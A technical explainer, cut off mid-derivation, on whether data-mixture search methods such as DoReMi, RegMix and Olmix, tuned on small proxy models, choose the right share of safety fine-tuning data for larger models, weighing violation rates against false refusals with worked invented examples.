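# Whether data mixtures tuned on small models set the right share of safety data for large ones

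## What is being searched for and what transfer would mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. During pre-training, they run trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and scientific papers through the network, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. During fine-tuning, they continue training on a far smaller set of examples, mostly requests paired with good answers. This turns the model from a text predictor into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others.

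Pre-training and fine-tuning both work by lowering the loss. The loss on a single token of the training text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is near zero when the probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. Pre-training sums the loss over every token, while fine-tuning usually sums it only over the tokens of the answer, which the model predicts given the request.

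Training text comes from several sources or categories, which researchers call domains. A data mixture specifies how much of each domain to use by assigning it a non-negative weight, with all the weights summing to one. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) writes the mixture as a vector k = (k₁, …, kₙ), where kᵢ is the probability of drawing a training example from domain i. The best mixture is the k that gives the trained model the lowest loss on text held out from training. Evaluating a single k therefore requires a whole training run.

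Those runs are expensive at full size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI made a fully open 32-billion-parameter model. The work took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Fine-tuning was a small part of this, but each supervised fine-tuning run still occupied 256 processors for 36 hours. At the same price, that is about $18,000 a run, so testing a hundred candidate mixtures would cost $1.8 million before evaluation. A similar search over pre-training mixtures would cost far more. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) notes that tuning domain weights directly on the tasks of interest can mean training thousands of models.

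Developers therefore train a small model, called a proxy, to choose settings for a larger one, called the target. In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) trained proxies of 30 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each, and targets of 1 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens. The computation in a training run grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so one of those targets takes about as much as a thousand proxies, and a set of 512 proxies takes just under half as much as one target. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that data teams at frontier AI companies routinely make pre-training decisions this way. The practice extends beyond pre-training. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter one.

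### What goes into a safety mix

Safety fine-tuning teaches a model which requests to decline, usually with three kinds of data. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, explains the purpose of each. Harmful requests paired with safe responses teach the model to refuse, benign requests paired with helpful responses keep it from becoming a "blind refuser", and general data preserves its broader helpfulness.

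The most useful benign requests are borderline prompts, which resemble harmful requests but are harmless. "How do I kill a Python process that won't stop?" is an example. A model that has learned to refuse whatever sounds violent will refuse this too, and training it on a helpful answer counteracts that tendency.

The safety share is the fraction of fine-tuning examples that teach safe responses to harmful requests. It excludes borderline prompts, which have their own weight. Published shares vary widely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that about 5% is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. In the fine-tuning data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, safety sources supplied 89,642 of 2,268,468 examples (about 4%) for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.8% for the 32-billion-parameter one. These examples are counted by source,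 so they may include some borderline prompts. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones, so the safety share ranged from 50% down to 17%. More general data protected the models' other abilities but reduced the gain in safety.

Because the weights sum to one, changing one means changing at least one other. The Manacá developers discovered this by accident when they raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 without changing the amount of general data. The general data's share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and wrongful refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion reversed most of the increase, though the test used only 34 prompts.

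Two numbers measure the outcome. The violation rate, also called the "unsafe rate" or "attack success rate", is the fraction of harmful requests to which the model gives a response that breaks the safety policy. An example of a violation is giving working steps to a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's email account without her noticing. The false refusal rate, also called "over-refusal", is the fraction of harmless requests, such as the question about the Python process, that the model refuses. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero.

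The safety share affects these rates in a roughly predictable way. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) varied the share in two models of about 7 billion parameters. Larger shares made the models safer and gradually less useful, and at very high shares immediate safety stopped improving while usefulness kept falling. In *DataRx* (2026), too, better safety generally came with more false refusals, but the same experiments found exceptions. Adding more safety examples from one dataset, BeaverTails, made the models less safe. A few examples from another, Aegis, helped a great deal, but adding more sometimes undid part of the gain. The paper's explanations, noisy examples in one case and narrow coverage in the other, are reasonable guesses.

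*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes a small search for a data mixture. After narrowing the number of safety examples to 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400, the researchers combined each with five amounts of over-refusal data, from 600 to 1,400, and compared the unsafe rate and over-refusal rate of the resulting models. They settled on 1,200 of each. Setting these two numbers for one base model took fifteen combinations, which makes it attractive to run the search on a small proxy model instead.

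### Prediction, rank invariance and selection

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a proxy on each of many mixtures, measures both rates each time, and uses the results to choose a mixture for the target. Saying that the results "transfer" could mean any of three things.

- **Prediction.** The proxy's rates reveal the target's. If the proxy wrongly refuses 6% of borderline prompts after training on some mixture, the target will refuse 6% as well, or some other figure that the developer can calculate from the 6%.
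- **Rank invariance.** If one mixture beats another on the proxy, it also does so on the target. The levels may be far apart. A proxy could violate the policy three times as often as the target on every mixture and still put the mixtures in the right order.
- **Selection.** The mixture that comes out best on the proxy is also the best one for the target. The order of the rest is irrelevant.

Perfect prediction implies rank invariance, and perfect rank invariance implies correct selection, provided that the developer chooses from the same candidates at both sizes. But no experiment shows that these claims hold exactly, and when they hold only approximately, one can be true without the others.

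*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) separates prediction from ranking for pre-training data by using two measures. Prediction error is the gap between the forecast score and the actual one, while decision accuracy is the fraction of dataset pairs for which the small experiment correctly identifies the better dataset. The paper criticizes earlier work on the grounds that a low prediction error does not show whether the error was low enough to make the right choice.

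For ranking, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which both Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, and *Olmix* (2026) report. It compares two orderings of the same items and runs from −1, for orderings that are exact reverses, to 1, for identical ones. Without ties the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of mixtures and d is the difference between a mixture's rank on the proxy and its rank on the target.

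The table below applies this to three mixtures, using invented numbers. The score is the sum of the two rates, so a lower score is better.

| Mixture | Safety share | Proxy: violation rate | Proxy: false refusal rate | Proxy: sum | Target: violation rate | Target: false refusal rate | Target: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 24% | 3% | 27 | 11% | 3% | 14 |
| B | 5% | 12% | 5% | 17 | 5% | 4% | **9** |
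| C | 10% | 6% | 8% | **14** | 4% | 8% | 12 |

The order is C, B, A on the proxy and B, C, A on the target. Two of the three pairwise comparisons agree, so rank invariance nearly holds, but the developer picks C when B is best on the target. The rank correlation is only 0.5 because one swap has a large effect with three items. If the top two of ten mixtures swapped places and the other eight kept theirs, the correlation would be 0.99, and the developer would still pick the wrong mixture. Swapping the two worst mixtures instead would also give 0.99 but would not affect the developer's choice.

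Choosing C makes the target's score 3 points worse than it would be under B, a difference researchers call regret. The target would refuse 8% of harmless requests instead of 4%, though its violation rate would be one percentage point lower. Regret is a fairer test than whether the developer picked the best mixture, because several mixtures may be about equally good, and missing the best one then hardly matters. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) makes the same point with real data, although it concerns hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) rather than mixtures. With 64 candidate settings per task, three ways of choosing by proxy gave average accuracy between 0.9 and 2.1 percentage points below that of the best candidate. The paper also warns that a high correlation over the whole pool does not guarantee a good choice near the top.

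In the table, the violation rate falls from A to B to C at both sizes, while the false refusal rate rises. Each rate therefore has a rank correlation of exactly 1 between proxy and target, but the choice based on the proxy is still wrong. This can happen because the best compromise between two competing rates depends on how fast one falls compared with how fast the other rises, and rankings discard that information. A study could therefore report perfect rank agreement on both rates without having shown that a proxy finds the right safety share.

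The answer also depends on how the developer weighs the two rates. A developer who counted a violation as ten times as bad as a false refusal would choose C at both sizes, so the proxy would have led to the right choice for the large model.

### From pre-training loss to refusals

DoReMi and RegMix, the best-known methods for choosing a mixture with small models, were developed for pre-training. DoReMi adjusts the weights according to a proxy model's loss on each domain, and Xie and colleagues consider it an advantage that the method requires no knowledge of the model's later tasks. RegMix trains many tiny models on different mixtures and fits a regression to their scores. Liu and colleagues describe it as a method for pre-training from scratch. Their key assumption is rank invariance, meaning that the ranking of mixtures stays the same across model sizes and amounts of training text. They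 tested this assumption on validation loss for a single domain of web text.

The same method can be applied to safety data, because a regression can be fitted to a violation rate as easily as to a loss. But this doesn't show that it would work there, and there are signs that even within pre-training its success depends on what is measured. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) trained proxies of several sizes on the same 55 mixtures. All of them predicted well how the mixtures would rank on the large model when the score was the loss on one web domain, as in RegMix, but a small proxy's accuracy generally depended on which loss was scored. Magnusson and colleagues saw a wider spread among question-answering benchmarks. For ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, experiments with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute gave consistent guidance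 about which data was better. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, only partly trained versions of the target model did better than a trivial guess.

Fine-tuning raises a further doubt, because a large model has already learned more than a small one when fine-tuning starts. The closest evidence concerns training settings rather than mixtures. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) compared nine settings for direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, across several model sizes. The rankings of these settings were unstable across sizes, and they were not consistently more similar between models closer in size. The scores came from chat and general-ability benchmarks, so they do not settle whether the same holds for refusals, but they suggest that rank invariance is a poor default assumption after pre-training.

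Even for pre-training, Chen and colleagues conclude that the best mixture changes with scale. The best weight for code and mathematics can be large when the budget of training text is small and lower as it grows, because the gains from them level off sooner than those from more varied web text. The best share of safety data may also change with scale, since smaller models seem to need a larger share than bigger ones to reach comparable safety.

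## How DoReMi and regression-based search choose a mixture

DoReMi trains a single proxy model and adjusts the domain weights during training. RegMix trains many proxies, each on one mixture throughout. Chen and colleagues sort most learned methods for fixed mixtures into these two families. The choice matters for safety data because DoReMi needs a loss at every training step, while RegMix needs only one number per finished proxy, which could be a violation rate.

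### DoReMi step by step

DoReMi uses three models. In Xie and colleagues' main experiment, the first two had 280 million parameters each, and the third, the target model, had 8 billion.

The developer first trains a reference model in the ordinary way on a default mixture. Its loss on each domain shows roughly how predictable that domain is for a model of this size.

The second model, the proxy, is the same size as the reference model. The excess loss on a token is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss, or zero if the proxy's loss is lower. Averaging over a domain's tokens gives λᵢ, the excess loss of domain i. The algorithm subtracts the reference model's loss because some text is hard for any model to predict, and an algorithm that used only the proxy's loss would keep adding weight to such text without much benefit. Xie and colleagues tried using only the proxy's loss, and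 also only the reference model's loss (favouring the domains the reference model found easiest), and neither worked as well as the difference.

The proxy trains by group distributionally robust optimisation, a technique that improves a model on whichever group of data it currently handles worst. In symbols, the aim is

min over proxy parameters, max over weights α, of Σ αᵢλᵢ

The inner maximum would put all the weight on the domain with the largest excess loss. The algorithm moves in that direction gradually, repeating four operations at each training step:

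1. Draw a batch with equal shares from all k domains and compute each λᵢ.
2. Multiply each weight by exp(ηλᵢ), where η is a step size, and rescale so that the weights sum to one.
3. Blend in a small uniform share c, which keeps every weight above zero.
4. Update the proxy's parameters, scaling each domain's loss by its new weight.

The second and third operations together are

αᵢ ← (1 − c) · αᵢ exp(ηλᵢ) / Σⱼ αⱼ exp(ηλⱼ) + c/k

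Xie and colleagues set η to 1 and c to 0.001. Suppose three domains have equal weights and excess losses of 0.1 for general data, 0.6 for harmful requests with safe responses, and 0.3 for borderline prompts with helpful answers. The multipliers are 1.11, 1.82 and 1.35, and the rescaled weights are 25.8%, 42.6% and 31.6%, which is a large shift for one step. Because each update multiplies the current weights, a domain whose excess loss stays above the others' keeps gaining weight until the proxy model's loss there approaches the reference model's.

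The algorithm averages each data source's weight over the whole run, and the developer discards the proxy. The developer then trains the target model normally on data drawn in the averaged proportions. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the target.

On the Pile, a public collection of text in 22 domains, this procedure raised the weight of one set of web pages from 11% to 61% and cut medical papers from 10.7% to 0.5%. The 8-billion-parameter model still had a lower loss on all 22 domains, including those whose weight fell. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples from very predictable domains and can learn little from very unpredictable ones, while training on the domains in between helps with the rest.

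The mixture DoReMi chooses depends on the proxy model. With a proxy of 1 billion parameters, it put the most extra weight on a different collection of web pages, yet the resulting mixture also had lower loss than the default on all 22 domains. Since such different mixtures can both lower loss on every domain, loss may not determine the weight of a small domain precisely. That would be a problem for safety data, where a developer cares about the difference between 2% and 10%.

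### What DoReMi would do with safety data

DoReMi would treat safe responses as text to predict. It would raise the safety domain's weight while the proxy trailed the reference model by more in predicting those responses than in predicting text from other domains. It would lower the weight once the proxy predicted them about as well as the reference model did. Neither change would depend on whether the proxy refuses when someone asks it how to build a weapon.

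The wording of the responses would therefore affect the safety share. If nearly all of them are the same one-sentence apology, a model can learn to predict them from a few examples, and the excess loss soon shrinks towards zero. If the refusals to the same harmful requests were long and varied explanations, the excess loss would probably stay higher for longer and DoReMi would give the safety data more weight.

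DoReMi also cannot represent the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering borderline ones. Each loss is computed on its own text, so the proxy model can get better at predicting both sets of responses at once, even though the two goals still conflict on new requests.

The developer also has to pick a default mixture, including its safety share, to train the reference model before the search starts. A reference model that saw very little safety data would predict safe responses poorly, so the proxy could match it quickly. The excess loss would then be small, and DoReMi might keep the safety share low for that reason alone. Xie and colleagues reduce the dependence on the starting point by running DoReMi again, with the weights from one round as the default mixture for the next. On a dataset with eight domains, the weights settled within three rounds, though the algorithm still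 chose them by loss.

### RegMix and its relatives

RegMix starts by sampling mixtures at random. Liu and colleagues drew 512 from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates weights that sum to one, and centred it on the domains' actual sizes. They trained a model of about 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of each mixture. They got one data point from each model, with the domain weights as inputs and a score as the output.

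Liu and colleagues then fitted two kinds of regression to the 512 points: a linear formula and LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. LightGBM predicted better. The fitted regression could predict the scores of a million new mixtures in less than 10 seconds on an ordinary processor. Because a single top prediction could be high by chance, they averaged the 100 mixtures with the best predictions and trained the target on that average. Training all 512 proxies took about 2% of the computation needed to train one 1-billion-parameter target.

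For the same training budget, regressions fitted to 512 proxy models, each trained on 0.2 billion tokens, ranked new mixtures more accurately than regressions fitted to 128 proxy models, each trained on 0.8 billion.

The sampling step would need to change for safety data. Liu and colleagues set the spread of the sampled mixtures by multiplying the domain proportions by a factor between 0.1 and 5, with larger factors keeping the samples closer to the actual proportions. If safety data made up 4% of the pool, then even at a factor of 5 its share would be below 1% in about 58% of the sampled mixtures, and between 2% and 10% in only about a fifth. Most proxies would therefore provide little information about the range that matters. A developer could centre the samples on that range. In *Olmix*, centring them on a mixture already believed to be good worked about as well as centring them on the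 domain sizes, while a poorly chosen centre gave clearly worse results.

*Olmix* describes RegMix and several similar methods as versions of one three-step scheme: train a "swarm" of proxies on different mixtures, fit a regression, and search for the mixture with the best predicted score. DoReMi doesn't fit this scheme because its weights change during a run. The methods that do fit differ a good deal, and the table compares five of them. In the table, m is the number of domains, and OlmixBase is the version the Allen Institute used while developing Olmo 3.

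| Method | Proxy size (parameters) | Number of proxy runs | Regression family | What each regression predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 1 million | 512 for 17 domains | LightGBM | One overall score |
| Data mixing laws | 70 to 410 million | 20 for 7 domains | Log-linear | One overall score |
| AutoScale | Same as the target | 2m + 1 | Power law | Each task separately |
| CLIMB | 350 million | 112 for 21 domains | LightGBM | One overall score |
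| OlmixBase | 30 million | 3(m + 1) | Log-linear | Each task separately |

The number of runs per domain ranges from about two in AutoScale to thirty in RegMix. The proxy models are closer in size than they look, since *Olmix* reports, from an inspection of RegMix's public code, that its "1 million" model has closer to 15 million parameters.

The regression families make different assumptions. A log-linear formula has the form

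score = c + exp(t₁k₁ + … + tₘkₘ)

where the k's are the domain weights, c is a floor that no mixture can get below, and each t says how strongly a domain pushes the score up or down. AutoScale's power law instead makes the loss fall with the number of tokens a domain contributes, so its best mixture can change as the total amount of data grows. LightGBM assumes no particular formula, which makes it flexible but hungry for data.

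Each method was published with evidence that its own regression fits well. *Olmix* suggests that the results disagree because different families of regression do best with different numbers of runs. With 24 domains, the log-linear formula was the most accurate from 75 runs upwards, while LightGBM still fitted poorly at 118. The recommendation of at least 3(m + 1) runs for m domains comes from these experiments. They measured bits per byte, the loss on a correct answer divided by its length in bytes, on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. Predicting a violation rate may well require more runs.

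A developer may have only a few thousand good safety examples, and a mixture may require more than that. *Olmix* caps each domain's weight at rN/R, where N is the amount of data available in the domain, R is the total amount the target model will train on, and r is the largest acceptable number of repetitions. With 10,000 safety examples, a million training examples in total and at most four repetitions, the safety share cannot exceed 4%. A proxy trained on a small sample uses too few examples to reach this limit, so a search without the cap could return a 10% share that the developer cannot supply. *Olmix* found that it worked best to let the proxies train on any mixture and apply the cap only in the final search.

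Adding a penalty for straying from the data's natural proportions also produced a mixture that worked better for the target despite a worse predicted score, presumably because the mixture with the best predicted score partly reflected errors in the regression. For safety data, though, the natural proportion just depends on how many examples someone happened to collect, so it would make more sense to penalise distance from a share that had already worked on a similar model.

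### A regression with three domains

Suppose a developer fine-tunes three proxies on mixtures of general, harmful-request and borderline data. The results, which are invented, are as follows.

| Proxy | General | Harmful-request | Borderline | Violation rate | False refusal rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 24% | 4% | 28 |
| 2 | 94% | 5% | 1% | 12% | 8% | 20 |
| 3 | 94% | 1% | 5% | 30% | 2% | 32 |

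Moving four points of weight from general to harmful-request data halves the violation rate and doubles false refusals. Moving four points to borderline data multiplies violations by 1.25 and halves false refusals. If these effects keep multiplying, the rates for a mixture with h% harmful-request data and b% borderline data are

violation rate = 24 × 0.5^((h−1)/4) × 1.25^((b−1)/4)

false refusal rate = 4 × 2^((h−1)/4) × 0.5^((b−1)/4)

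This is the log-linear formula, fitted once for each rate, with the floor c set to zero. Three runs are just enough to determine it. Real measurements contain noise, and the *Olmix* rule would require at least twelve runs.

Now the developer can search without training anything. Suppose general data must stay at 90%, leaving 10% to divide between harmful-request and borderline data. A split of 5% and 5% gives a predicted violation rate of 15% and a predicted false refusal rate of 4%, which sum to 19%. A split of 9% and 1% gives rates of 6% and 16%, which sum to 22%. The best split in whole percentages is 7% harmful-request and 3% borderline data, with rates of 9.5% and 8% and a sum of 17.5%. If the developer decides that a violation is twice as bad as a false refusal, the best split becomes 8% and 2%. This takes a second search but no new proxies, which is an advantage over DoReMi.

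A linear formula fitted to the sum of the two rates would have recommended a much worse mixture. In that formula, each percentage point of harmful-request data lowers the sum by 2 and each point of borderline data raises it by 1. It therefore recommends 10% harmful-request data and no borderline data, and predicts a sum of 9. According to the two curves above, that mixture would have a sum of about 27, most of it false refusals. A linear formula always recommends an extreme like this. So does a single log-linear formula fitted to the sum, because the exponential does not change which mixture has the lowest predicted sum. The search finds the compromise only when each rate has its own curve. *Olmix* found a milder version of this effect, in which separate regressions for each task led to better targets than one regression for the average.

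In this example, the developer had to hold general data at 90% because neither the violation rate nor the false refusal rate measures the model's other abilities. Adding four points to both safety domains cuts predicted violations by more than a third and leaves false refusals unchanged, so an unrestricted search would keep adding safety data until no general data was left. A regression can optimise refusals, but the developer has to include a score for general ability or set a minimum share of general data.

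### A loss law for fine-tuning

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, designed a regression method specifically for fine-tuning. They assume that the loss on domain i follows

Lᵢ = Cᵢ · (Nᵢ + uᵢ(N − Nᵢ)^vᵢ)^(−βᵢ) + Eᵢ

Here N is the total number of training tokens and Nᵢ the number from domain i. The term with uᵢ and vᵢ converts data from other domains into an equivalent amount of domain-i data, since training on instruction following, for example, also helps a model with mathematics. Eᵢ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, Cᵢ sets the scale of the loss that more data can remove, and βᵢ sets how quickly that part falls as data is added.

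To find the five constants for each domain, Li and colleagues fine-tune a model on a small sample with equal amounts from every domain. They then change one domain at a time to a third, a half, twice and three times its original size, and fine-tune again after each change. This takes four runs per domain plus the initial one. A standard optimiser then uses the constants to find the weights that minimise the sum of the domain losses for the full amount of data.

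They tested the method on instruction following, mathematics and code, using four models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained each model on 21 mixtures spread evenly over the possible weights. On average, the method's mixtures gave a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) only 0.66% higher than the best of the 21.

They also applied it to Tulu 3, an open collection of fine-tuning data that includes a safety domain. For Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, the method raised the safety share from 4.65% to 25.25% and cut mathematics from 58% to 13%. It chose these shares because the law predicted they would lower the total loss, without measuring refusals. Average perplexity did fall, from 2.127 to 2.080, but perplexity on held-out safety text rose slightly, from 2.214 to 2.231, even though the share of safety data had grown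 more than fivefold.

The model's safety score rose from 47.4 to 52.7. This score is the average of ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises toxic statements about minority groups, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether it chooses true answers over common misconceptions. A model could do well on both and still explain how to pick a neighbour's lock, or refuse every question about killing a Python process. The result is therefore weak evidence that a 25% safety share is good, particularly since other developers have used around 5%.

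The large share also depends on the choice to count each domain's loss equally in the objective. If a developer split the safety domain into harmful requests and borderline prompts, the same examples would contribute two terms to the sum and might receive a different total weight. Li and colleagues allow for multipliers that make some domains count more than others, but a developer can't tell from the loss how large the multiplier for safety should be.

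Tang, Zhang and colleagues compared all three approaches on Tulu 3 in *CAUSALMIX* (2026). They reran DoReMi and RegMix with 0.5-billion-parameter proxies, fitting RegMix to validation loss, and reused Li and colleagues' published proportions. The table gives the resulting safety scores, measured only on TruthfulQA, for 0.5-billion-parameter models trained on two amounts of data.

| Method | 100,000 examples | 400,000 examples |
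|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| DoReMi | 25.3 | 26.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 26.2 | 41.6 |

RegMix went from first to last as the amount of data grew. Tang and colleagues do not report the safety share each method chose, and each score comes from a single random seed, so any one number is weak evidence. But the scores suggest that choosing a mixture by loss leaves this kind of safety score largely to chance. Tang and colleagues' own method fits its regression to benchmark scores, including TruthfulQA, rather than to loss.

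### Starting from pre-trained models of different sizes

A pre-training run starts from random parameters, so a developer can make the proxy as small as they like. Fine-tuning needs a proxy that is already pre-trained, and useful pre-trained models do not come in sizes like 1 million parameters. *FastMix* (2026) proposes a faster search based on gradient descent. The researchers wanted a fine-tuning mixture for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the smallest suitable proxy had 1.5 billion parameters. These runs took so much compute that they cut the number of proxies for RegMix and CLIMB to 64. Each search still took over 115 processor-hours, compared with 2.2 for their own method.

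Using a proxy therefore saves less computation. Training RegMix's original 512 proxies took a fiftieth of the computation of one target run. Tang and colleagues also trained 512 proxies, with 0.5 billion parameters and 100,000 examples each, for a target with 7 billion parameters and 800,000 examples. If computation is proportional to parameters times data, their search took about four and a half times as much as fine-tuning the target. The search can still be worthwhile if the developer reuses the results for several targets, or for a much larger one.

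The more serious problem is that the proxy and the target have already learned different things. The loss law makes it possible to see what this does to the weights. If the domains do not help one another and all have the same β, the total loss is lowest when each weight is proportional to

Cᵢ^(1/(1+β))

In the experiments of Li and colleagues, β was about 0.05, so the weights are nearly proportional to the constants Cᵢ, and the floor Eᵢ does not affect them. Suppose that a larger model has learned enough in pre-training to halve the constant for safety data, while the other constants stay the same. The best ratio of safety data to data from each other domain then also falls by almost half. A search on the small model would return nearly twice the right ratio, even with a perfect regression and no noise. If pre-training lowered every constant by the same factor, the best mixture would not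 change.

Li and colleagues raise a related objection to small proxies: the proxy and the target may have been pre-trained on different data, so the proxy's best weights may not apply to the target. They instead fit the law on the target model itself, using small samples of data. This avoids transferring results between model sizes, but the developer must extrapolate from a small amount of data to a large one. The number of fine-tuning runs on the target also grows with the number of domains, and would be 25 for the six domains of Tulu 3.

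They also noticed that models from the same family, such as two sizes of Llama, responded similarly to changes in the mixture. They suggest that shared pre-training data may be the reason, and that a smaller model might therefore be able to supply the constants for a larger one in the same family. This is still a hypothesis, and it is based on perplexity for instruction following, mathematics and code.

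The proxy and target models can also differ in their earlier fine-tuning. *FastMix* used an instruction-tuned proxy, which means its developer had already trained it to act as an assistant. Such models usually refuse some harmful requests before any new training begins, so a search that starts from one would estimate how much safety data is needed to maintain or improve those refusals. A target model that starts as a plain text predictor has to learn to refuse from scratch and would probably need more safety data.

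## How well mixture rankings by loss carry over to larger models

A data mixture tuned on a small model is most likely to suit a large one when both are pre-trained from scratch. Both models start with no prior learning, and loss, the usual score, changes smoothly as a model grows. Most of the evidence that mixtures transfer between sizes comes from this setting.

### From DoReMi to measured rank correlations

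The first well-known success was DoReMi, in which Xie and colleagues used a 280-million-parameter proxy model to choose the data mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model had lower loss than a model trained on the default mixture, and its average accuracy on five tests of question answering and text completion was 6.5 percentage points higher. It also matched that model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. A mixture chosen at one size can therefore help a model about thirty times as large. But the experiment compared only two mixtures, so it doesn't show whether the proxy found the best one for the larger model or would have ranked others correctly.

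Xie and colleagues also varied the size of the proxy and trained an 8-billion-parameter target on each resulting mixture.

| Proxy size (parameters) | Target's average loss over 22 domains |
|---|---|
| No proxy (default mixture) | 1.64 |
| 70 million | 1.53 |
| 150 million | 1.52 |
| 280 million | 1.40 |
| 1 billion | 1.54 |

Every proxy's mixture improved on the default, but the largest proxy, with 1 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest. This suggests that the gap in size is not the only obstacle. Xie and colleagues suspect that their optimisation algorithm works less well on bigger models. Their 1-billion-parameter proxy did not beat an ordinarily trained model of the same size on any of the 22 domains. Problems with the algorithm may also explain why the two largest proxies favoured different collections of web pages. Liu and colleagues say that instability is common in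 methods of this kind. An unstable search can return different mixtures at different sizes even if the true ranking of mixtures stays the same.

Liu and colleagues tested the ranking by training 64 models of 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each, with mixtures they had not used to fit their regression. They ranked the models by loss on one collection of web text and compared that order with the one predicted from their tiny proxy models. The rank correlation was 0.971 with LightGBM and 0.880 with the linear formula. When they tested LightGBM on new mixtures at the proxies' own size, the correlation was 0.985, so moving to much larger models and 25 times as much data reduced accuracy very little. The mixture chosen with RegMix also gave a lower loss than any of the 64, which is evidence that the method can also select a good mixture.

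However, the test was easy in one respect, because the web text used for scoring was also one of the training domains, and its weight in the sampled mixtures could range from 0 to 100%. A model of any size predicts a kind of text better after training on more of it. A model trained on that web text alone averaged 46.8% on a set of capability benchmarks, close to the RegMix mixture's 47.3%. This overlap can't fully explain the result, because Liu and colleagues also removed the web text from the training data and still found a mixture with lower loss on it than the alternatives.

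*Olmix* used a broader score, the average bits per byte over 52 tasks. It also compared the two sizes directly, without a regression, by training a proxy and a 1-billion-parameter target on each mixture. The rank correlation between proxy and target was about 0.89 or higher for proxies of 15, 30 and 60 million parameters, and 0.73 for proxies of 1 million.

The last figure does not refute RegMix, whose "1 million" proxies are closer to 15 million parameters by the *Olmix* count. The two papers seem to count parameters differently. A language model stores a list of numbers for every entry in its vocabulary, and in a very small model this table can hold most of the parameters. Liu and colleagues leave the table out of their counts, while the architectures listed in *Olmix* match their stated sizes only if it is included. The smallest *Olmix* proxy has 100,352 vocabulary entries with 16 numbers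 each, so its table has 1.6 million parameters and the rest of the network has only about 12,000. The 15-million-parameter proxy has about 1.6 million parameters outside the table, close to the size of RegMix's proxies. The two results are therefore consistent with proxies ranking pre-training mixtures well when they have a million or so parameters outside the vocabulary table, but not when they have only about 12,000.

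### Agreement among the best mixtures

A correlation over all mixtures can be high even if the proxy ranks the best ones poorly. Randomly sampled mixtures include many bad ones, such as mixtures with almost no web text, and these perform badly at every model size. The proxy easily ranks them below the good mixtures, which raises the correlation. The best mixtures have similar scores, so a given error is much more likely to reverse their order.

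This effect can be large. Suppose the scores of many mixtures on the proxy and the target are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. A regression method picks its mixture from those that score best on the proxy, where the correlation is much lower. It is only about 0.65 among the best tenth and about 0.54 among the best hundredth. Even an overall correlation of 0.97 falls to about 0.85 in the best tenth.

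*Olmix* reports a case in which the ranking of two mixtures reversed on larger models. The researchers chose one mixture using a separate regression for each family of tasks (mathematics, code and question answering) and the other using a single regression for the overall average. The first mixture did better on 30-million-parameter models, but the second did better on 1-billion-parameter targets, at 0.774 bits per byte against 0.777 (lower is better). The researchers attribute the reversal to noise in the transfer from proxy to target.

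The reversal hardly matters, because the two scores are nearly the same. The mixtures that RegMix and DoReMi found also had nearly the same benchmark averages, 47.3% and 46.8%. In pre-training, picking the second or fifth best mixture instead of the best therefore usually makes little difference.

A developer choosing a safety share compares only plausible mixtures, perhaps 3%, 5% and 8%, because shares such as 0% and 90% can be ruled out without an experiment. A correlation measured over the whole range of possible mixtures therefore overstates how well a small proxy model would rank these candidates. Ranking them wrongly would do little harm only if the violation rate and false refusal rate changed as little between neighbouring shares as the loss does.

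### How the proxy's learning rate can change the winner

A proxy can also rank data wrongly because of how the developer trains it. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. In most comparisons of training data, researchers use the same learning rate for every candidate. Wang and colleagues argue that they should instead compare the lowest loss each dataset gives when the settings are tuned to it, because the team that trains the final model will tune its settings to whichever dataset it receives.

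A small change in learning rate can reverse the ranking of two datasets. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a public web dataset, and again on a version from which they had removed more near-duplicate pages. They used two similar learning rates that a practitioner might reasonably choose. At the lower rate, the original dataset was better on both loss and the average of five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the more heavily deduplicated version was better. The model was the same size throughout, so scale did not cause the reversal. The rankings changed less when the researchers varied other settings, including the batch size and the number of tokens per parameter.

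They explain the reversal by approximating the effect of a single training step on the validation loss:

change in loss ≈ −η (gᵥ · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

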